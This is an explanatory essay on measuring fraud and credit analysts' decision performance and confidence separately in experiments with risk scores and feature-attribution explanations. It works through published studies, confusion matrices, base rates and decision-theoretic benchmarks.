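# Experiments on analysts using tabular risk scores: how to measure performance and confidence separately

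## The review task and the quantities to be measured

Banks, lenders and online shops receive more payments and applications than their staff can read. Many let a statistical model rate every case, settle the clear cases by automatic rule, and pass the doubtful ones to a human analyst. The analyst sees the facts of the case, usually the model's rating, and sometimes an explanation of that rating, and then decides whether to approve or decline. A controlled experiment gives analysts different versions of the screen, called arms, and compares the results, usually to find out whether the rating or the explanation improves decisions. Whether it makes analysts more confident is a separate question, because confidence and decision quality can change independently.

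### A fraud alert and its score

In an invented example, someone orders two phones from an online shop for 480 dollars, with a card that is new to the account and a shipping address that differs from the billing address. The shop's database stores the order as one row of a table, with a column for each recorded feature, such as the amount, the age of the account and the country of the internet connection. A model trained on older orders, for which the shop now knows whether the payment was fraudulent, turns the new row into one number, the risk score. The score ranks cases by risk or, in some systems, estimates the probability of the bad outcome, here fraud.

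Thresholds on the score then determine which payments an analyst reviews. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at a large online merchant, with scores from 0 to 1000. The system approves payments that score under 500, which are 82.1% of the total, and declines those over 617, another 3.2%. The rest, about 147 in every 1,000 payments, fall in the review band and go to an analyst. The order for the phones scores 560, so it appears as an alert on an analyst's screen.

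At this merchant, only 15% of the payments under review are fraudulent, although all their scores lie between 500 and 617 out of 1000. Reading a score of 560 as a 56% chance of fraud would therefore be badly wrong. *CredWise* (2026), a paper on credit-risk assessment, notes that a model may rank applicants well even when its probabilities are unreliable. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) warns that such numbers may mislead the experts who read them. An experimenter therefore has to tell participants what the score means before they see the first case.

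### What an explanation of the score looks like

A feature attribution splits the score among the features of the case. For the phones it might look like this:

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Base value (average score of past payments) | 310 |
| Shipping address differs from billing address | +120 |
| Card new to the account | +95 |
| Order value of 480 dollars | +70 |
| Internet connection in the billing country | −60 |
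| Account three years old | −45 |
| All other features together | +70 |
| **Risk score** | **560** |

SHAP is the best-known method for listing how much each feature contributes to a model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The contributions and a base value always add up to the output: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where f(x) is the model's output for the case, φ₀ is the base value, and each other φ is the contribution of one feature.

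A model with two features illustrates how SHAP calculates contributions. Suppose the expected score is 310 with neither feature known, 450 if only the address mismatch is known, 400 if only the new card is known, and 600 with both. The mismatch adds 140 points if it comes first and 200 if it comes second. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the mismatch gets 170 points. The card adds 90 points if it comes first and 150 if it comes second, so it gets 120. Together they account for the 290-point difference between 310 and 600. LIME, an earlier method, instead fits a simple linear model to the risk model's outputs for inputs close to the case. Lundberg and Lee point out that, with LIME's usual settings, the contributions may not add up to the score.

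The result also depends on what the case is compared with. For the phones, there are 250 points to explain if the comparison is with the average payment, but only 10 if it is with the average payment in the review band, which might score 550. A feature that most payments in the band share could then lose nearly all its weight. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An experiment on "explanations" therefore tests only one method with one set of choices.

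Screens rarely show every contribution to the score. The merchant's analysts saw the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. If a screen showed only the five named features of the phone order, the visible contributions would add up to 490, and the system would have approved a payment with that score without review.

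Some screens add reason codes, short statements that a program derives from the attribution by fixed rules. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give "Age value of 70 is high" as an example. Their screen showed the score and its percentile, a bar chart of the four largest contributions, the reason codes, and a panel with the raw features. For the phones, the first reason code would probably be "Shipping address differs from billing address".

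### Counting right and wrong decisions

Once the true outcomes are known, every decision falls into one of four groups, whose counts form the confusion matrix. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Amarasinghe and colleagues report for 500 payments in the arm where analysts saw the data and the score. The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, and the researchers assumed that the colleague would decide correctly.

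| | Judged fraudulent | Judged legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly fraudulent | 37 (true positives) | 38 (false negatives) | 75 |
| Truly legitimate | 51 (false positives) | 374 (true negatives) | 425 |
| Total | 88 | 412 | 500 |

The true positive rate is the share of frauds that the analysts caught, here 37 of 75, or 49.3%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that they mistook for fraud, 51 of 425, or 12%. The base rate is the share of all payments that were fraudulent, 75 of 500, or 15%.

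Several common measures of the analysts' performance depend on the base rate, which is a property of the cases. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 411 of 500, or 82.2%. Approving every payment would have given an accuracy of 85%. If analysts with the same true and false positive rates had reviewed 500 payments of which half were fraudulent, they would have caught about 123 frauds and raised 30 false alarms. Their accuracy would have fallen to 69%, and the share of their alarms that were correct would have risen from 42% to 80%, even though their ability to tell fraudulent payments from honest ones was the same.

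### Performance, confidence, reliance and opinion

Performance is how good the decisions are when scored against true outcomes and stated costs. The confusion matrix provides the counts needed to calculate it. Many experiments also record decision time, because a slower analyst clears fewer alerts.

Confidence is the analyst's own report of how likely the decision is to be right. Weerts and colleagues call the model's risk score its "confidence score", which can be confused with the analyst's confidence. The phone order has a risk score of 560 for every analyst, but one may decline it feeling certain and another feeling unsure, and an experimenter can only find that out by asking. The experimenter can then compare the answers with the decisions to see whether stated confidence matches the share of correct decisions (calibration) and whether it is higher for correct decisions than for incorrect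 ones (metacognitive sensitivity).

Reliance is how far the final decision follows the model, whether the model is right or wrong. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no recommendation on 100 alerts and is right on 80. One analyst follows those 80 recommendations and overrides the 20 errors, so every decision is correct. A second analyst also follows 80 recommendations and therefore has the same reliance, but 60 of them are correct and 20 are wrong. This analyst also overrides the other 20 correct recommendations, so the accuracy of the final decisions is 60%.

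Some studies measure reliance from participants' decisions, while others ask participants to report it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, counted how often participants agreed with the AI. They agreed 58.9% of the time without an explanation and 56.6% with one, a difference that was not significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used a questionnaire in which participants rated their own reliance from 10 to 50. Such a rating measures what people believe about their own behaviour, which may not match their logged decisions.

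Analysts' opinions of the explanation are a separate quantity. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked fraud analysts to rate on a five-point scale whether the explanation covered all the relevant information, helped them decide faster, and was useful. Other studies ask about clarity or trust. These questions make sense only in arms that have an explanation, so they cannot be used to compare those arms with the rest, whereas analysts in every arm can be asked how confident they are in a decision.

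Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured most of these quantities separately, and their results show why this is worthwhile. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, on tabular data about fraud, credit, income and maternal health. The participants worked with no explanation or with one of eight variants of the Shapley method. No variant reliably improved accuracy. Three raised the odds of a higher confidence answer to between 1.49 and 1.58 times the odds without an explanation, while another left them almost unchanged, at 1.02 times. The variant that participants found clearest was not among the three that most increased confidence.

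*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which performance improved with no gain in confidence. Twenty-seven participants solved visual puzzles, first alone, then with the AI's answer in view, then with an explanation added, and could revise their answer and their confidence each time. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while mean confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. With the explanation, accuracy was 48.8% and confidence rose to 3.81. The sample is small, and visual puzzles differ from rows of payment data. No comparison group looked at the puzzle again without an explanation, so the extra look may account for part of the final rise in confidence.

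Explanations do not always make people more confident. In the parole experiment, mean confidence was 16.60 without AI, 16.36 with the AI's advice and 16.46 with advice and explanation, and the differences were not significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found no effect of explanations on confidence, although participants were more confident when the AI's advice was correct and when the AI's certainty was high. An experimenter cannot assume the direction of the effect on either confidence or performance.

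### The two basic contrasts

Jesus and colleagues ran their experiment in three stages: data only, data plus score, and data plus score plus explanation. Most of the design relies on two comparisons. Comparing the first stage with the second measures what the score contributes, and comparing the second with the third measures what the explanation contributes once analysts already have the score. Each comparison needs separate measurements of performance and confidence.

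A common shortcut is to compare people who have no help with people who have both the score and the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study of five anaesthetists because this comparison could not separate the value of the explanation from the value of the prediction. In the puzzle experiment, the AI's answer raised accuracy by 12.8 points and the explanation lowered it by 1.0. Comparing only people working alone with people who had the full display would show a gain of 11.8 points, which could be mistaken for a success for explained AI.

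In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) assigned 300 people to use tabular data to judge either incomes from census records or the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Participants worked with no AI, with a prediction, or with a prediction and a rule that explained it. On the census data, the group given explanations did better than the group without AI (p < 0.001). A researcher with only those two groups might have credited the explanation, but the group given only the prediction also did better than the group without AI, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). On the reoffending data, no pair of groups differed significantly.

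### Computation, simplified tasks and real work

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of testing for explanations: functionally grounded evaluation, which involves no humans; human-grounded evaluation, in which humans do a simplified task; and application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do their real task.

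Tests without humans compute some property of the explanation. A typical one removes features in order of their supposed importance and records how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Such tests help find faults in an attribution method, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that better scores on them did not go with higher clarity or confidence among the people who used the explanations. A newer variant replaces human readers with language models. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge forecasts of household electricity use, with and without written explanations, and found no gain in accuracy on any of five tasks. A test like this is cheap and may weed out a poor explanation early, but the confidence a language model reports does not measure how sure an analyst would feel.

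Weerts and colleagues tested people on a simplified task. In their first experiment, 102 students judged ten alerts about whether a person's income was above 50,000 dollars, using five features and the model's score, and then judged the same alerts again with a SHAP explanation. Accuracy was 59% without the explanation and 61% with it, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than five points. This is good evidence that SHAP did little for these students, but weaker evidence about fraud analysts, who know their field and may have dozens of features to consider.

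Experiments with professionals on their own work avoid that gap, but analysts are few and their time is expensive. The fraud experiments of Jesus and colleagues and of Amarasinghe and colleagues relied on the same three analysts. Hundreds of reviewed payments can show fairly precisely how those three respond to a score or an explanation, but they give little information about how much analysts differ.

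## Two experiments with the same fraud analysts and different conclusions

The three analysts who took part in both fraud experiments worked for the same merchant, with the same model, on payments from the same months. Their decisions were less accurate when they saw the risk score in the first experiment, but more accurate when they saw it in the second. Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, ran the first experiment and published it in 2021. Several of them then redesigned it with a group at Carnegie Mellon University. The second study appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in final form at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024.

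### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues sampled 1,300 review-band payments from November 2019 so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts, all experienced users of the system, could only accept or decline. They reviewed 200 payments with the data alone, then 200 with the score added, then 900 with the score and an explanation. All the analysts followed this order so that they could get used to each addition gradually. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each method covered 300 payments, 100 per analyst, and all three used the same display so that analysts would respond to the content of the explanations rather than their appearance.

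The researchers measured accuracy, true and false positive rates, and decision time. They set the significance level at 0.10, whereas many fields use 0.05, so they accepted a difference as real if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. They made the explanation arms large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points. Analysts rated the explanation after each explained case, but the researchers did not ask how confident they were in the decision.

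| First experiment | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

With the score on screen, the analysts decided about 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell by 11 points, to roughly that of a coin toss. The fall in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the 0.10 level but not at the usual 0.05. On a small subset of payments that all three analysts reviewed, agreement between pairs of analysts also fell, from 77% with the data alone to 63% with the score. The lower figure was no better than chance, given how often they approved payments.

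Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the different share of fraud in each arm. The published percentages are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 reviews in the data-only arm and 104 among 196 in the score arm. These analysts missed most frauds, so an arm with more fraud would have lower accuracy whatever they were shown. If half the reviews in each arm were fraud, the same true and false positive rates would give accuracies of about 60% in the data-only arm and 53% in the score arm, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to about 7.

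Accuracy was between 5.5 and 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone. Jesus and colleagues highlight this improvement in their abstract, but their tests found no significant difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the first study had reported that explanations significantly improved accuracy, which overstates what it found. Neither experiment found that explanations significantly affected accuracy when analysts already had the score, but the two reached different conclusions about the score itself.

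### The redesign

Amarasinghe and colleagues objected in particular that half of the payments in the first experiment were fraudulent, far more than analysts see at work, and that accuracy treats every error as equally costly. For the second experiment, they kept the natural base rate of 15%, used payments that the analysts had not seen before, and let the analysts escalate suspicious payments, as in the live system.

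The experiment had seven arms with 500 payments each: data only, data and score, the same three explanation methods, and two with deliberately useless explanations. The main outcome was "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, with missed frauds weighted more heavily than false alarms. After each case in every arm, the analysts rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the decision and whether they had enough information. The significance level was again 0.10.

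| Second experiment | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Revenue lost | Mean time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
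| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| Random explanation | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| Irrelevant explanation | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03). Almost all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The analysts caught about the same share of frauds as before, and since missed frauds are the expensive errors, lost revenue hardly changed.

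Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy, revenue lost or escalations. The analysts caught 38% to 41% of frauds with explanations and 49% with the score alone, a difference of seven or eight frauds among the 75 or so in each arm. That difference was not significant either, but with so few frauds per arm, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of this size or a modest benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments with 7,706 participants and found that explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations to performance over AI advice alone.

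The times reported in the second experiment include more than the time analysts spent on a case. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds to every escalated payment to account for the senior colleague's work. Analysts who saw only the data escalated 5.9% of payments, so this adds about 35 seconds to their average, compared with about 13 seconds to the average with the score. Without the addition, the averages are about 44 and 38 seconds, so the analysts themselves saved roughly 6 seconds per payment of the reported 28. Most of the reported gain in speed therefore depends on the time assumed for each escalation.

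The finding that explanations slow analysts down is better supported. Analysts took significantly longer with SHAP (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03) than with the score alone. Without the penalty, they averaged 48 and 49 seconds in those two arms, about ten seconds more than with the score alone and also longer than with only the data.

### Confidence rose when decisions did not improve

The analysts chose 5 on the confidence scale, meaning "I'm sure", for 12% of payments with the data alone and for 24% with the score (p < 0.00001). With explanations, the share was 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. The increases over the score alone were significant for LIME and TreeInterpreter but not for SHAP. In the final version of the study, the reported rise for explanations as a group is over 10 points. The preprint's figures for the three methods average 32%, a rise of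 8 points.

The analysts' ratings of the information followed the same pattern. They rated it 4 or 5 for 43% of payments with the data, 54% with the score, and 60% to 68% with explanations.

Escalation is a second measure of confidence, because an analyst who feels unsure can hand the case on. When analysts saw the score, their confidence ratings rose and escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% (p = 0.003). The researchers had predicted that explanations would reduce escalations by making analysts more confident. Ratings did rise again with explanations, but the escalation rate was between 2.6% and 3.2%. This is only weak evidence that escalations don't change with confidence, because a rate of 2.2%, or 11 payments in 500, left little room for a further fall.

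LIME had the highest confidence ratings and the greatest loss of revenue, although the revenue difference was not significant. In the first experiment, the same analysts had been least inclined to agree that LIME's explanations helped them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues thought this might be because the explanations were repetitive. One feature appeared in 90% of them, and LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features. Analysts can evidently feel surer of decisions made with explanations they like less.

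### Random and irrelevant explanations

In the random arm, each explanation listed six features chosen at random from those the model uses. In the irrelevant arm, it listed true but useless facts about the payment, such as the last two digits of the IP address or the seconds in the time stamp. In both arms, the colours that marked a feature as suspicious or reassuring were also random. These arms were placebos, to test whether merely having an explanation changes what analysts do. The researchers mixed the two kinds of explanation so that analysts would not see a long run of obviously useless ones and change their approach.

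The analysts were significantly less confident with random and irrelevant explanations than with any of the three real methods, and about as confident as with the score alone. With these explanations, they also rated the available information lower than in the data-only arm, although they had the same data plus the score.

These analysts were less confident, but Amarasinghe and colleagues found that their accuracy and the revenue lost were similar to those in the other arms with a score. Their escalation rates, 1.2% and 1.6%, were the lowest in the experiment, although lower confidence should have raised them if it made analysts more cautious. The rate with random explanations was significantly below the 3.2% with SHAP (p = 0.03), even though analysts reported more confidence with SHAP. The content of an explanation therefore affected how sure these analysts said they were but did not visibly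 affect how well they decided.

### Practice, time and the order of the arms

Both experiments presented the information in a fixed order. In the second, the analysts saw the data first, then the score, then the real explanations, starting with SHAP, and finally the random and irrelevant ones. Together they had reviewed 500 payments before they saw their first score, and 2,500 by the time they reached the last two arms. Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned payments to the arms at random, which makes the cases comparable but does not make an analyst at the start of the experiment comparable with the same analyst some weeks later.

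Gains in accuracy, speed and confidence after the first arm could therefore come from the score, practice, or anything else that changed in the meantime. Haag left such experiments out of the meta-analysis because when the same people work under several forms of support, what they learn under one carries over to the next.

Confidence fell at the end, which is the best evidence that practice isn't the whole explanation. If confidence simply grew with experience, it would have been highest in the last two arms. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who randomised what reviewers saw, also found that reviewers became faster with experience but not more confident.

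Even so, the fall does not prove that real explanations raise confidence. Practice alone could have lifted the share of "sure" answers to 35% by the end, and useless explanations could then have irritated the analysts enough to bring it down to 24%. The ratings would look much the same, even though the real explanations had contributed nothing. Boredom after 2,500 payments could also have lowered the share. The last arms do show that ratings depend on more than experience.

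Amarasinghe and colleagues themselves suggest that the order of the arms may explain why the analysts were slower with SHAP than with random explanations (p = 0.08). SHAP came first, and the analysts may have later learned to ignore explanations that did not help. The 600-second penalty accounts for the difference more simply. Without it, the analysts averaged about 48 seconds with SHAP and 49 with random explanations. The reported difference comes from the higher rate of escalation with SHAP, and there is no sign that the analysts had learned to skip the explanations and review cases faster.

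In the first experiment, accuracy fell after the first stage. Practice would normally raise accuracy, so it would have weakened the main finding. Fatigue could have contributed to the fall, but the design makes this impossible to check.

### What three analysts can show

All 3,500 reviews in the second experiment come from three people, so its p-values are very weak evidence of how a fourth analyst would respond. Even if explanations slowed down half of all fraud analysts and sped up the other half, three analysts picked at random would all respond in the same direction one time in four.

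Amarasinghe and colleagues checked whether one unusual analyst had produced the results. One of the three was much faster than the other two but showed the same pattern across the arms. A regression that allowed for each analyst's average speed and the value of the payment gave nearly the same effects on time as the simple comparison. This rules out the possibility that the effects arose because a fast analyst happened to review more cases in one arm, but three analysts are still too few to represent the profession. The researchers point out that these were all the analysts available for this deployment. That is a fair defence of using the results to decide what this merchant should do, but not of applying them elsewhere.

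In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts said that in their normal work they regularly receive feedback on their performance and on particular cases they got wrong. They received none in the experiment. This is another limit of the study, because they might have learned to use the explanations better if they had found out when they were mistaken. They also asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanation to direct them to the relevant data instead of just giving them more to read.

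### Why the score helped in one experiment and not in the other

The two experiments differ in at least ten ways.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | About 50% | 15% |
| Possible decisions | Accept, decline | Accept, decline, escalate |
| Payments per arm | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Period of the payments | November 2019 | 26 September to 20 November 2019 |
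| Analysts' experience of such an experiment | None reported | The first experiment |
| Questions after a case | About the explanation, in explanation arms only | About confidence and information, in every arm |
| Main measure of performance | Accuracy and error rates | Revenue lost |
| Placebo arms | None | Random and irrelevant explanations |
| Statistical tests for decision time | Rank-based tests | t-tests |
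| Interviews | None | With all three analysts |

Several of these differences cannot explain the reversal. Both studies also report accuracy, so the new measure of performance is not the cause. The tests for decision time do not affect accuracy. The placebo arms and the interviews came after the analysts had finished using the score, so they could not have changed how the analysts used it.

Amarasinghe and colleagues favour the base rate as the explanation. It accounts for much of the difference in accuracy between the two experiments. At 15% fraud, the error rates from the first experiment would give accuracies of about 77% without the score and 72% with it, instead of 62% and 51%. The score still lowers accuracy in that calculation, so adjusting for the base rate does not by itself reverse the result.

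The base rate could also have affected the results through the analysts' expectations, although expectations alone don't explain what changed when the score was shown. In the first experiment, half the payments were fraudulent but the analysts declined a quarter or fewer, perhaps because they were used to seeing little fraud. The score could have made them decline even fewer, since a payment that scores 560 is normally legitimate. But analysts who become more willing to approve payments catch fewer frauds and also raise fewer false alarms. When the score was shown in this experiment, the share of frauds caught fell from 36% to 25%, while the false positive rate rose from 16% to 20%.

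The option to escalate could matter because it lets analysts hand off the cases they find hardest. The researchers counted escalated payments as correct, but this did not create the gain in accuracy. Among the payments that the analysts decided themselves, accuracy rose from about 75% with the data to 82% with the score, slightly more than the published difference. It is unknown whether they would have decided differently without the option to escalate.

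Experience may also help explain the different conclusions. Before the second experiment, the analysts had already reviewed hundreds of payments with scores under test conditions, and they may have learned how much weight to give a score in the review band. The questions could also have contributed, because having to state one's confidence after every payment may encourage more careful decisions. In the first experiment, the analysts answered no questions during the two stages that tested the score.

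The difference between the two results could also be due to chance. When both experiments are adjusted to a 15% fraud rate, the score lowered accuracy by about 5 points in the first and raised it by about 6 in the second. The gap between these effects is about 10 points, with a standard error of about 5 if every review is treated as independent. If the score had the same effect in both experiments, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

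The researchers made all these changes together, so the comparison cannot show which one caused the reversal. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial design choices can produce misleading results, and their evidence fits that conclusion. To test whether the base rate caused the reversal, an experimenter would have to give comparable analysts samples with 15% and 50% fraud during the same period, with the same options and questions, and see whether the effect of the score changed.

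## Defining the decision and scoring performance

To judge a decision, an experimenter needs to know which choice was best given the information on the screen, rather than how the case turned out. Suppose one in ten orders like the one for the two phones is fraudulent, and missing a fraud costs nearly four times as much as refusing an honest customer. Approving the order is then the right decision, even if the buyer proves to be a thief.

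### The parts of a decision problem

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) takes its definition of a decision problem from statistical decision theory. An experimenter has to settle each part of the problem before collecting data.

| Part | Meaning | In the fraud review |
|---|---|---|
| States | What may be true but is unknown when the analyst decides | The payment is fraudulent or legitimate |
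| Actions | The choices open to the analyst | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Payoffs | The gain or loss from each action in each state | A loss of 3 times the amount for approving a fraud |
| Prior probability | How likely each state is before the analyst sees the case | 15% of payments under review are fraudulent |
| Signals | The information shown, and how it relates to the state | The order data, the score of 560, perhaps an explanation |

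An analyst who knows how often payments with a score of 560 are fraudulent can use that rate instead of the prior probability when judging a payment with that score.

The payoffs determine how high the probability of fraud must be before declining makes sense. In the second fraud experiment, declining a legitimate payment cost 0.8 times its amount and approving a fraudulent one cost 3 times its amount. If the probability of fraud is p, the expected loss as a multiple of the payment amount is 0.8 × (1 − p) for declining and 3 × p for approving. These are equal at p = 0.8 / 3.8, so declining is better when p is above about 21%. An analyst who declines a payment that is 70% likely to be legitimate may therefore be acting sensibly.

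Different payoffs give different thresholds. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a card issuer that loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% when it approves an honest one. Refusing an honest payment costs the issuer 20 dollars because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it 20 dollars. The issuer should therefore refuse a 480-dollar payment if the probability of fraud is above about 6%, but a 20-dollar payment only if the probability is above about 34%. If 10% of orders like the one for the phones are fraudulent, Elkan's issuer should refuse the order, while the merchant should approve it.

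Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a well-known German credit dataset, refusing a good borrower has a cost of 1, lending to a bad one has a cost of 5, and the two correct decisions have a cost of 0. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so the table is wrong as a record of the bank's cash. An experimenter can still use it to compare decisions on the same applications, because it measures each decision against the best one for that applicant and ranks decisions exactly as cash would. But if two arms contain different shares of bad borrowers, their total costs will differ partly because of who applied.

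### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers cannot call participants biased for missing the best decision if the experiment did not give them enough information to find it. They illustrate this with an imagined study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants see the details of each flight, a model's prediction and "the model's confidence in its prediction". They know that the model is 80% accurate and that each mistake costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are late. Those who also see explanations follow more of the model's wrong predictions, and the imagined study's researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

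The missing base rate matters a great deal because it affects how often a predicted delay is correct. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay is correct 80% of the time, and participants should act on it. If 15% are late, it is correct only 41% of the time, and a participant who is penalised equally for both errors should book anyway. The confidence figure could make up for the missing base rate, but only if participants knew exactly which probability it represented, and the instructions left that vague.

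Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Their definition of a decision problem applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one arm, and only 7 consistently evaluated decisions by the same rule they used to reward them.

Hullman and colleagues use an ideal, rational decision-maker as a fixed point from which to measure how far people fall short. To the objection that this standard is unrealistic because people do not calculate like this, they reply that they do not expect anyone to behave rationally. They also accept that a randomised experiment can show that AI advice raised accuracy even if participants knew neither the base rate nor the payoffs. But such an experiment cannot show that the people without the advice were deciding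 badly.

The published percentages for the first fraud experiment imply that analysts who saw the score approved about 152 payments, of which about 78 were fraudulent. They would have been right slightly more often if they had declined everything. Unless the researchers told the analysts that the sample contained far more fraud than their daily work, they had good reason to approve as often as they did, even though the result looks like a strong bias towards approval.

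Hullman and colleagues distinguish four errors that are still possible when participants have the necessary information. Participants may start from the wrong base rate, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from what they read, or choose the wrong action for what they believe. Under the merchant's costs, an analyst who thinks the phone order is 30% likely to be fraudulent and approves it has made the fourth error. The experimenter has to ask for the probability as well as the decision to detect this error.

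Experimenters may assume that professional participants already know the base rate and the costs. Hullman and colleagues object that an experiment that doesn't state them also tests whether the analysts' beliefs match the researchers' assumptions. The instructions would remove most of this doubt by stating that about 15 in every 100 of these payments are fraudulent, and that approving a fraud costs nearly four times as much as declining an honest payment of the same size. But analysts may normally work with mistaken ideas about both, and an experiment that corrects those ideas no longer shows how they use a score at work. A merchant who wants to know that can leave this information out, but should then report what the analysts did without calling it irrational.

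### The rational benchmark

The rational benchmark is the best expected result that an ideal decision-maker could reach with the information shown. For each possible signal v, this decision-maker works out the probability of each state s, chooses the action a with the highest expected payoff u(a, s), and then averages over all the signals:

R(V) = E over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) given v ) ]

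In an invented example, a merchant has 1,000 payments of 100 dollars each in the review band, and 150 of them are fraudulent. The only signal is the score, which the merchant uses to sort the payments into three groups. A missed fraud costs 300 dollars and a wrongly declined payment costs 80.

| Score | Payments | Frauds | Loss from approving all (dollars) | Loss from declining all (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
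| 500–539 | 500 | 20 | 6,000 | 38,400 |
| 540–579 | 300 | 30 | 9,000 | 21,600 |
| 580–617 | 200 | 100 | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 45,000 | 68,000 |

Someone who knew only the base rate would have to treat all payments alike, and would approve them at a loss of 45,000 dollars. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) call this result the rational baseline in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. With the score, the ideal decision-maker approves the first two groups and declines the third, which sets the benchmark at a loss of 6,000 + 9,000 + 8,000 = 23,000 dollars. The difference of 22,000 dollars is the value of the information in the score, and the experimenter can measure results against it. Analysts who lost 34,000 dollars, for example, would have captured half of that value.

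Wu and colleagues point out that results below the baseline are not enough to show that participants learned anything from the display, since an ideal decision-maker would have done better without looking at it. If results are above the baseline, participants did get useful information from the display.

The same calculation can reveal a poor design before anyone takes part. Wu and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people use a forecast to decide whether to salt a parking lot. Participants lose 10 points for salting unnecessarily and 100 for leaving an icy lot unsalted. The baseline is −7.96 points and the benchmark is −5.69. If the experimenter pays a dollar per trial plus one cent per point, an ideal participant earns 92.0 cents without reading the forecast and 94.3 cents by reading it, and few people would study a chart carefully for an extra 2.3 cents.

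Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from the features and the score on the screen cannot raise the benchmark, because the ideal decision-maker already uses all the information they contain about the case. If the screen shows every input to the model, even the score adds nothing to the benchmark. Any benefit from such an explanation must therefore come from helping real people use information that they had but did not fully use. The proof does not cover explanations that include features missing from the rest of the screen. These can add new information, so an experimenter who wants to test the explanation itself should show those features in the other arms too.

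Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments with texts. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and without explanations their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available. Explanations raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and most of the explanations added little to what their decisions already reflected. These explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Researchers could have found this difference in advance by running a pilot without explanations. But Guo and colleagues made the comparison after the results were known, and in the hotel task randomly highlighted words also raised accuracy by 7 points, so potential value does not fully explain why a display helps.

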